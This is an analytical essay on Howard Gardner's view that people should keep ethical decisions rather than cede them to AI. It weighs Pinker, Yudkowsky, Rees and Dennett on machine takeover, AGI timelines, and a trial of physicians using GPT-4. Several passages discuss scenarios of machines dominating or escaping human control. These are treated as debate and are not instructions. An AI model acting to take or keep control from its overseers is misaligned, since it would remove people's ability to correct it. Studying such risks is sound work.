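Steven Pinker, a psychologist like Gardner, made the best-known argument for calm about AI. Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal itself comes from elsewhere. He argues that human despots want to dominate because natural selection gave humans that drive, and that engineers have no reason to build it into a machine. He expects engineers to add safeguards as a matter of common sense, as the designers of table saws and space heaters did.

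Pinker and Yudkowsky both hold that intelligence and goals are separate. Pinker concludes that a clever machine needn't want to rule, while Yudkowsky concludes that it needn't want anything good. They disagree about how many chances people will get. Pinker expects slow progress, with "humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage" and correcting mistakes as they appear. Yudkowsky thinks people may have to get the first smarter-than-human machine right on the first try.

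Pinker's argument hardly addresses Gardner's worry about ceding decisions, which doesn't depend on machines being hostile. The city's software never wanted to run the city. People may even cede decisions more readily to a machine without ambitions, because they see no reason to watch it. Pinker also assumes that people keep hold of the screwdriver, but they give it up when they cede a decision. He does answer part of Gardner's forecast. If machines have no wish to dominate, they are less likely to start the "open warfare" Gardner predicts between people and "newly emerging creatures."

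The writer Rolf Dobelli called the fear of a takeover irrational and reached a position close to Dennett's. *Self-Aware AI* (Dobelli, 2015) separates "humanoid" AI, which serves goals that people specify, from "alien" AI, which would be self-aware and might enslave everyone. He argues that only real evolution could produce the alien kind. Human thought took about two billion years and a large share of the Earth's living matter to evolve. Even if evolution in silicon ran a hundred or a thousand times faster, self-aware AI would be roughly a million years off.

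The arithmetic is fine, but Dobelli applies it to the wrong question. Engineers train machines on what people have already written and done, rather than starting from the silicon equivalent of a single cell. And a machine doesn't need self-awareness to do damage. Dobelli half concedes this when he ends by locating the danger in "our over-reliance" on AI, a point he credits to Dennett.

His remedy is less convincing than Dennett's warning. He says that when a program grows too big for anyone to understand, people can turn it off and write a more elegant one. But as Dennett's example of the Internet shows, they can do this only if they can manage without the program in the meantime. The city that let its analysts retire without replacing them could not easily do so.

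In his three-sentence answer, *I Could Be Wrong*, the physicist Freeman Dyson (2015) says he doesn't believe that thinking machines exist or will exist in the foreseeable future. If he is wrong, he says, his thoughts about the question are irrelevant, and if he is right, the whole question is irrelevant. The question would still matter, though, to anyone worried about giving machines authority. Dennett, for example, objects to putting machines in charge because they can't think.

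### A lesser place

The astronomer Martin Rees agreed with Gardner that humans will lose their position, but he was much less interested in how they will react. In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, Rees (2015) points out that brains face chemical and metabolic limits that silicon doesn't, and that the Earth has billions of years ahead of it. Over that span, he expects human thought to be a brief prelude to a machine culture that spreads through space. He says people disagree about the speed of the change but largely agree on its direction.

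That last claim was too strong even for the writers grouped with him. Pinker thought a machine that matched the whole human mind was possible in principle but unlikely in practice, because nobody would have an economic motive to build one. Dyson expected no thinking machines at all.

Gardner's forecast that people will resist "a lesser niche" concerns the coming years, while Rees's covers billions of years, so both can be true. Even ten centuries of resistance would be brief on Rees's scale, though it would matter a great deal to the people who lived through it and might affect which machines came afterwards. Rees does not treat the near future as settled, either. He wants guidelines for responsible innovation, and he imagines a "hyper computer" that gives whoever controls it dominance over international finance and strategy, so a human would still be in control at that stage.

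Scott Draves, a software artist, thought old and new systems could live together. In MIRI's extracts, he observes that when evolution produced complex cells, many-celled organisms and brains, the earlier systems survived and the new ones worked with them. This is reassuring about extinction, and a more hopeful precedent for people than the Neanderthals. It offers little reassurance about dominance by machines, because single cells are still everywhere but decide little about what the bodies around them do.

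### How much time there is

Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015), the founders of the AI company DeepMind, gave one of the more careful estimates in *General Purpose Learning Machines*. They expected human-level AI to take "a generation of talented researchers" with plenty of computing power, and rejected the idea that it was imminent. They saw a benefit in the wait, which would give the field time to work through the safety and ethical questions. Pinker joked that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away, as it always had been.

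Demis Hassabis, who now runs Google DeepMind, has since brought forward the date by which he expects artificial general intelligence, by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) reports that he told *The Wall Street Journal* in October 2026 that he expected it by 2028 or perhaps 2029. Earlier in the year he had been saying three to five years, according to a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). This is only a forecast, and Hassabis has a company to promote, but his new date is about fourteen years after the 2015 answers, which is less than a generation and slightly earlier than Pinker's range.

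A shorter timetable most weakens the arguments that depend on slow progress, including Pinker's screwdriver argument and the DeepMind founders' reassurance. In his own answer, Russell had warned against confidence in slow progress, using the example of Leo Szilárd, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than a day after the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared that nobody would ever extract useful energy from atoms. Dennett's and Gardner's worries about ceding decisions depend much less on the date, since a city can give up control of its budget to a program far short of general intelligence.

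In the same interview, 澎湃新闻 reports, Hassabis said that laws passed before people properly understand the technology will almost inevitably be the wrong ones, which he considers worse than having none. If he is right about that and about the date, lawmakers have two or three years left to understand the technology.

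## Which decisions does Gardner want people to keep, and why?

Gardner wants people to keep resolving ethical dilemmas themselves, but he is willing to let machines do nearly all other mental work. This rule does not appear in the 2016 essay. He arrived at it over the following decade, mostly in short posts about education, and his reasons changed more than his conclusion. In 2017 he argued mainly that professional work calls for human judgment. By 2025 he thought that some decisions belong to people even when a machine might decide more wisely.

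### What a professional is for

Gardner had assumed that AI would leave the learned professions more or less alone until he came across Richard and Daniel Susskind's book *The Future of the Professions*. In The Good Project's *Artificial Intelligence and the Professions*, a 2017 post for his research group on work and citizenship, he admits that this was naïve. But he thought most discussions skipped the main thing professionals do, which is making complex judgments, many of them ethical, when they can't be sure of the facts. An auditor has to decide when to report a questionable practice, and to whom. A doctor has to decide how to explain the likely course of a disease to families who differ widely in what they know.

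Gardner expected readers to answer that engineers could build this sort of judgment into AI too, and that human professionals often judge badly. He offered several considerations in response, some stronger than others, but didn't try to refute either point.

One of Gardner's reasons is that a program doing professional work carries ethical assumptions, which ought to be as explicit as the ethics code of *The New York Times*, which runs to more than fifty pages. This is a good argument for disclosure but hardly one for keeping the decision in human hands. A hospital could publish its program's assumptions and still let the program decide. Doctors have unstated assumptions too, and theirs are harder to uncover because a doctor can't be tested on a thousand slightly altered cases, as a program can.

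Gardner's argument is stronger when he turns to rival programs. He argues that there is no single best way to audit accounts or plan a lesson, and that different ways favor different values. Suppose one auditing program reports every doubtful item, which protects investors, and another reports only probable fraud, which spares honest firms a lot of trouble. Someone has to choose between them, and a "meta-program" that made the choice would also favor some values over others. Gardner would "for now" rather leave the choice to human professionals. He quotes the Roman question about who guards the guardians, but that question applies to the professionals too, so it isn't by itself a reason to give a human the final choice.

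The Good Project post also discusses what happens if AI breaks down, perhaps because hackers have tampered with its ethics. Society would then need people who still have professional skill. An employer can easily lose such people, as happened in the city that let its budget analysts retire. But this is only a reason to keep trained people in reserve, and they could practice on old cases while the machine decided the new ones.

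His remaining reason is personal. Gardner had a medical problem that would take months to resolve, and he talked to his doctors often, to one of them every day. He valued these conversations largely because the doctors were human and shared with him "a common fate". No improvement in machines would weaken this reason, since the doctor will also fall ill one day and die. But it only supports having a human doctor to talk to, and that doctor could be explaining a treatment that a program chose. Gardner also allows that his grandchildren or great-grandchildren may be just as satisfied talking to AI.

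### Anything that people can write down

In *CHAT GPT*, Gardner (2023) predicted that large language models would come to master any task that people can spell out in words or symbols. This undercuts part of what he wrote in 2017, because if a profession can spell out its standards in fifty pages, a machine can presumably learn them.

Gardner also looked forward to "joint human-computational ventures" in economic planning, political positioning, and "military strategies and decisions". These are about as high-level as decisions get, but people can work on them with machines without ceding them. If a general asks a program for ten plans and picks one after her staff has examined them all, people still decide. But the army has ceded the decision if the program picks and she has ninety seconds to object, even if the army calls this a joint venture. Gardner doesn't say which kind of venture he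 had in mind.

Two remarks in the same essay point toward his later view. Gardner writes that AI systems are not "existentially" afraid of climate change, nuclear war or deadly viruses, which extends his point about the doctor's common fate to the whole species. He also thinks ChatGPT could combine different cultures' ideas of good work and good citizenship into one synthesis, but he doubts people would abide by it, given how often they have ignored the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Human beings wrote that declaration, so people can ignore a good moral code whether a person or a machine drafted it.

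### Where he draws the line

Gardner's fullest statement of the rule builds on his book *Five Minds for the Future* (2005), which described five kinds of mind worth cultivating. The disciplined mind masters a field such as history or biology, the synthesizing mind combines large amounts of information from different sources, and the creating mind produces new ideas that other people adopt. The respectful mind treats other people decently. The ethical mind thinks through hard cases in work and citizenship, such as whether a doctor should prescribe a treatment at a facility where a relative has a financial interest.

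In *Five Minds…Rethinking Education in the Era of AI General Intelligence*, Gardner (2025) concedes the work of the disciplined, synthesizing and creating minds to machines, because he thinks AI can equal or surpass Nobel laureates and the faculties of major universities at it. He would still like his grandchildren to have all five minds, and he sees no reason for anyone to stop writing poems or tinkering in a lab.

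Gardner has a separate reason for not leaving respect to machines. He has no doubt that designers can make AI treat people respectfully, and he traces the skill back to Joseph Weizenbaum's therapist program Eliza. But a person who left respect to a device would miss direct encounters with other people, without which, he writes, one would "hardly be alive". Respect in this sense is more a practice than a decision, so the question of what to cede to machines mostly concerns the ethical mind.

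Gardner does not want to leave the resolution of dilemmas "completely" to non-human entities, although he grants that AI's guidance may be wiser than most people's. He says human beings are the guardians of the planet, their own species and other living things, and cannot give up that role even to machines cleverer than themselves. He adds, in a remark he half admits is morbid, that if anyone is to destroy the planet, it should be human beings and not machines they have built and can no longer control.

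The guardian claim concerns who is entitled to decide, so better programs wouldn't weaken it, as they might weaken Gardner's preference for human professionals "for now". Gardner (2025) makes a related remark about democracy in *Education in the Second Quarter of the Twenty-First Century*. He says people under an autocrat can't truly grapple with ethical dilemmas, because those in power dictate the answers. That is too strong, since someone deciding whether to hide a neighbor from the secret police faces a very hard dilemma. But the remark suggests that he would object even to a wise machine that settled every public question, because it would leave citizens in roughly the position he thinks they are in under an autocrat.

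### Guardians who decide badly

The best case for a right to decide regardless of results comes from ordinary self-government. A competent adult may refuse an operation that her surgeon is right to recommend, and a country doesn't lose its claim to independence because its neighbor would run it better. On this view, people under perfect management would have lost something, because they would no longer be responsible for how they live. Besides, "better" often has no neutral meaning. Whether to flood a valley for a hydroelectric dam is partly a dispute about what matters, and somebody has to settle it before anyone can say that a machine decides such cases well.

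Gardner seems drawn to duties of this kind. In his 2026 essay on the fate of the species, he recalls walking a dozen blocks through heavy snow to a Saturday service in Scranton, Pennsylvania, when he was twelve. Nobody else came. The rabbi conducted the whole service anyway, at the normal pace, and explained afterwards that "God does not count house." Gardner thinks the answer has shaped his standards ever since. Having learned duty that way, he may well feel that people should keep making these decisions whether or not they are good at it.

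The case against starts from the word "guardian". A guardian looks after someone else's interests, and a court can remove one who squanders a child's inheritance. The patient who refuses surgery risks her own life, but people who destroy a planet also kill children and every other species without their consent. If, hypothetically, human leaders ran a 1% risk of nuclear war each year and a machine in charge of the weapons ran a 0.1% risk, the chance of at least one war over a century would be about 63% under the leaders and about 10% under the machine. Guardians who kept control at those odds because they thought the decision was theirs to make would fail the people in their care.

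A defender could answer that people are still acting as guardians when they give a machine a limited job that they can take back, as parents do when they hire a nanny. This is probably the most defensible form of Gardner's view. But it makes results matter again, because the main reason to be able to take the job back is that it might go badly. It also requires people to keep enough power to take it back, since people who have lost control of the planet can still feel responsible for it but can do little to guard it. Gardner has doubts that they will keep that power. In remarks at his sixtieth college reunion, *End of the Anthropocene?*, Gardner (2025) said that computational systems are almost universally expected to succeed humans as the dominant force. He hoped that people would work alongside entities that may be smarter and "perhaps wiser" than they are.

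Alongside the guardian claim, Gardner refers readers to *AI and Diplomacy*, a post he wrote with Furuzawa that fits the claim awkwardly. They ask what a "computer-as-diplomat" would need, and conclude that it would need skill with language, logic and other people but could do without much self-knowledge. This doesn't flatly contradict the guardian claim, since a diplomat who only carries out instructions isn't the one deciding. But they also mention Robert Blackwill's view that diplomats should know how far they can tolerate policies they disagree with, and they doubt that this belongs high on the list of essential skills. Such self-knowledge might lead an ambassador to resign rather than deliver an ultimatum she thinks monstrous, a choice Gardner would surely call an ethical dilemma.

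### From "completely" to "at most"

Gardner's 2026 statements drop the word "completely." In the February essay, he writes that moral life, including how people treat one another, "cannot and should not be consigned" to a machine, however wise, and that "at most" AI may lend a hand. In *Genes, Jeans…and Jellybeans!*, published in June, Gardner (2026) says the same of bringing up people who want to do good work and be good citizens. Taken literally, the 2025 wording would let a hospital use a program to settle routine disputes over the next free bed and send the hard ones to a committee, while the 2026 wording would let the program only advise the committee.

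The dates don't deserve much weight. Harvard Gazette's *How AI could radically change schools by 2050* (2025) reports that Gardner had already told a Harvard panel that September he didn't believe "for a minute" that respect and ethics could or should go to machines. He may just be more guarded in some sentences than in others. The 2026 sentence is also about moral life as a whole, which a person can keep while handing over a few dilemmas. Its "cannot" is odd, because people plainly can let a chatbot settle their moral questions, and the 2016 warning would be pointless if they couldn't. He presumably means that a moral life lived by a machine on someone's behalf would no longer be that person's own.

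### Who will be able to judge the advice?

Gardner imagines a boy named Howie who grows up in the 2030s. In the post on education in the second quarter of the century, Howie asks his favorite chatbot what to study, how to handle an ethical dilemma at work, and how to vote on a controversial ballot measure. He still marks the ballot himself, so formally he has taken advice without ceding the decision, but that means little if he couldn't have recognized bad advice.

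Gardner's position is weakest here, because people need the knowledge he makes optional to make the decisions he wants them to keep. A family deciding whether to stop a dying man's treatment has to know his chances. If they can't tell a reliable prognosis from an unreliable one, whoever supplies it has largely made the decision for them. In an interview that Hess (2026) published as *Howard Gardner*, Gardner proposes that every child master reading, writing, mathematics and basic coding. From about the age of ten, students would be free to follow their own interests with AI, peers and coaches. He had qualified this in June by saying that no one should be allowed simply to "drop out", though no one should have to follow every trail.

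In the 2025 essay on the five minds, Gardner says people still need a view from "The Top of the Mountain". They may not need the details of history, but they need to understand what history is, how historians work and how others can twist it, so that they can tell a sound account from a nefarious one. They also need "The Tools of Interrogation", the skill of questioning several AI systems and comparing their answers. He credits this idea to Anthea Roberts, a legal scholar who wants to reverse the Socratic method by teaching students to ask the questions. In his interview for a Chinese journal, Gardner similarly says students needn't memorize the names of presidents or the outcomes of wars if they can find them and know what to ask about them.

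Nobody knows how much history a person needs in order to assess a history written by ChatGPT, or how much biology to assess a medical opinion from Claude. Gardner acknowledges this and calls for experiments to find out, but he proposes his curriculum before that evidence exists. If it turned out that judging a historical account takes ten years of reading history, he would have to make the elective a requirement. Roberts told the panel that people will become the director of the actor and the editor of the writer, and that this takes "very strong faculties", the Harvard Gazette reports. Since editors usually develop those faculties by writing, her comparison gives his proposal little support.

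Mindy Kornhaber, an emerita professor at Penn State and an old friend of Gardner's, pressed the point in an exchange he published as *Comments from Colleagues*. She distinguishes knowing facts from knowing how to do something. People learn to evaluate an argument the way they learn to play the piano, by practice. A chatbot can list the steps, but most people turn to it to avoid the practice. She guesses that 98% of the students who use it want to save the effort for something more fun, and she concedes that scholars have complained about new tools since the ancient Greeks. Still, her objection is a serious problem for the tools of interrogation, because a good follow-up question about a drug trial tends to occur to someone who has read drug trials. Comparing several systems won't always help, because they may have learned the same mistake from the same sources.

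In the same exchange, Gardner's wife, Ellen Winner, wants children to study the traditional disciplines through twelfth grade because they train the mind. Gardner answers that young people can enter the disciplines through something they care about, such as their family's history, and can come back to them at 30, 60 or 90. That suits people who learn for pleasure, but it is less useful to a 30-year-old juror who needs the judgment this week. Susan Engel, a professor at Williams College, suggests that children go deep in at least two fields, and she doesn't much mind which. This would leave students most of the freedom Gardner wants for them. It would also answer much of Kornhaber's objection if judgment learned in one field carries over to others, which the experiments would also need to test.

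In *AI Changes NOTHING About What Students Need to Learn*, Hess rejects Gardner's whole approach. He quotes Gardner's prediction of a few years of basic schooling and replies that people must already know a good deal to spot an AI's errors or connect its answers to anything else. He cites the sociologist Gabriel Rossman, who says that careful use of AI helps him at work because he finished his education decades ago. When Hess made the case for broad academic knowledge to Gardner in August 2026, Gardner said he was all in favor of it but that American schools had not achieved it. He said more teenagers could once name the Three Stooges than the three branches of government. This is a fair complaint about schools, but it doesn't explain why students would learn more civics once they could decline it. Hess's argument is stronger, and it matters more to Gardner's position than to Hess's, because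 Gardner needs citizens who can oversee machines smarter than they are.

### Does a human final say help?

Even an expert who makes the final decision may not improve on the machine. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 92 practicing physicians. Each chose tests and treatments for five cases based on real patients, with information arriving in stages. Both groups had the usual reference sources, and one could also use GPT-4.

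The doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, but about the same as GPT-4 alone. They scored 0.9 points lower than GPT-4 alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 9 points lower to 7.2 higher. So the trial detected no benefit from giving doctors the final say, although the interval is wide enough that there could be a real benefit or harm. The trial ended in April 2024, and models have improved greatly since, which probably makes it harder for a doctor to add anything. An earlier meta-analysis of 106 experiments, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

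These results count against Gardner's 2017 position, because choosing tests and treatments on incomplete information is the sort of judgment he said professionals were for. This part of his case weakens as machines improve, as does Dennett's worry about machines with more authority than competence. We still need people who can step in after a breakdown, and doctors who share their patients' fate, but neither needs to make the final decision on treatment.

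The trial's results challenge the guardian role much less, because Gardner never based it on people scoring well. The trial couldn't have tested that role, because the experts who wrote the scoring guides had already decided what counted as good care, which is the kind of decision Gardner wants people to keep. The results still matter, though. If giving humans the final say came to make treatment measurably worse, those who insisted on it would owe the patients an explanation. An experiment closer to Gardner's concern would give doctors an AI adviser whose recommendations reflected a slanted view of what patients ought to want, and count how many doctors noticed.
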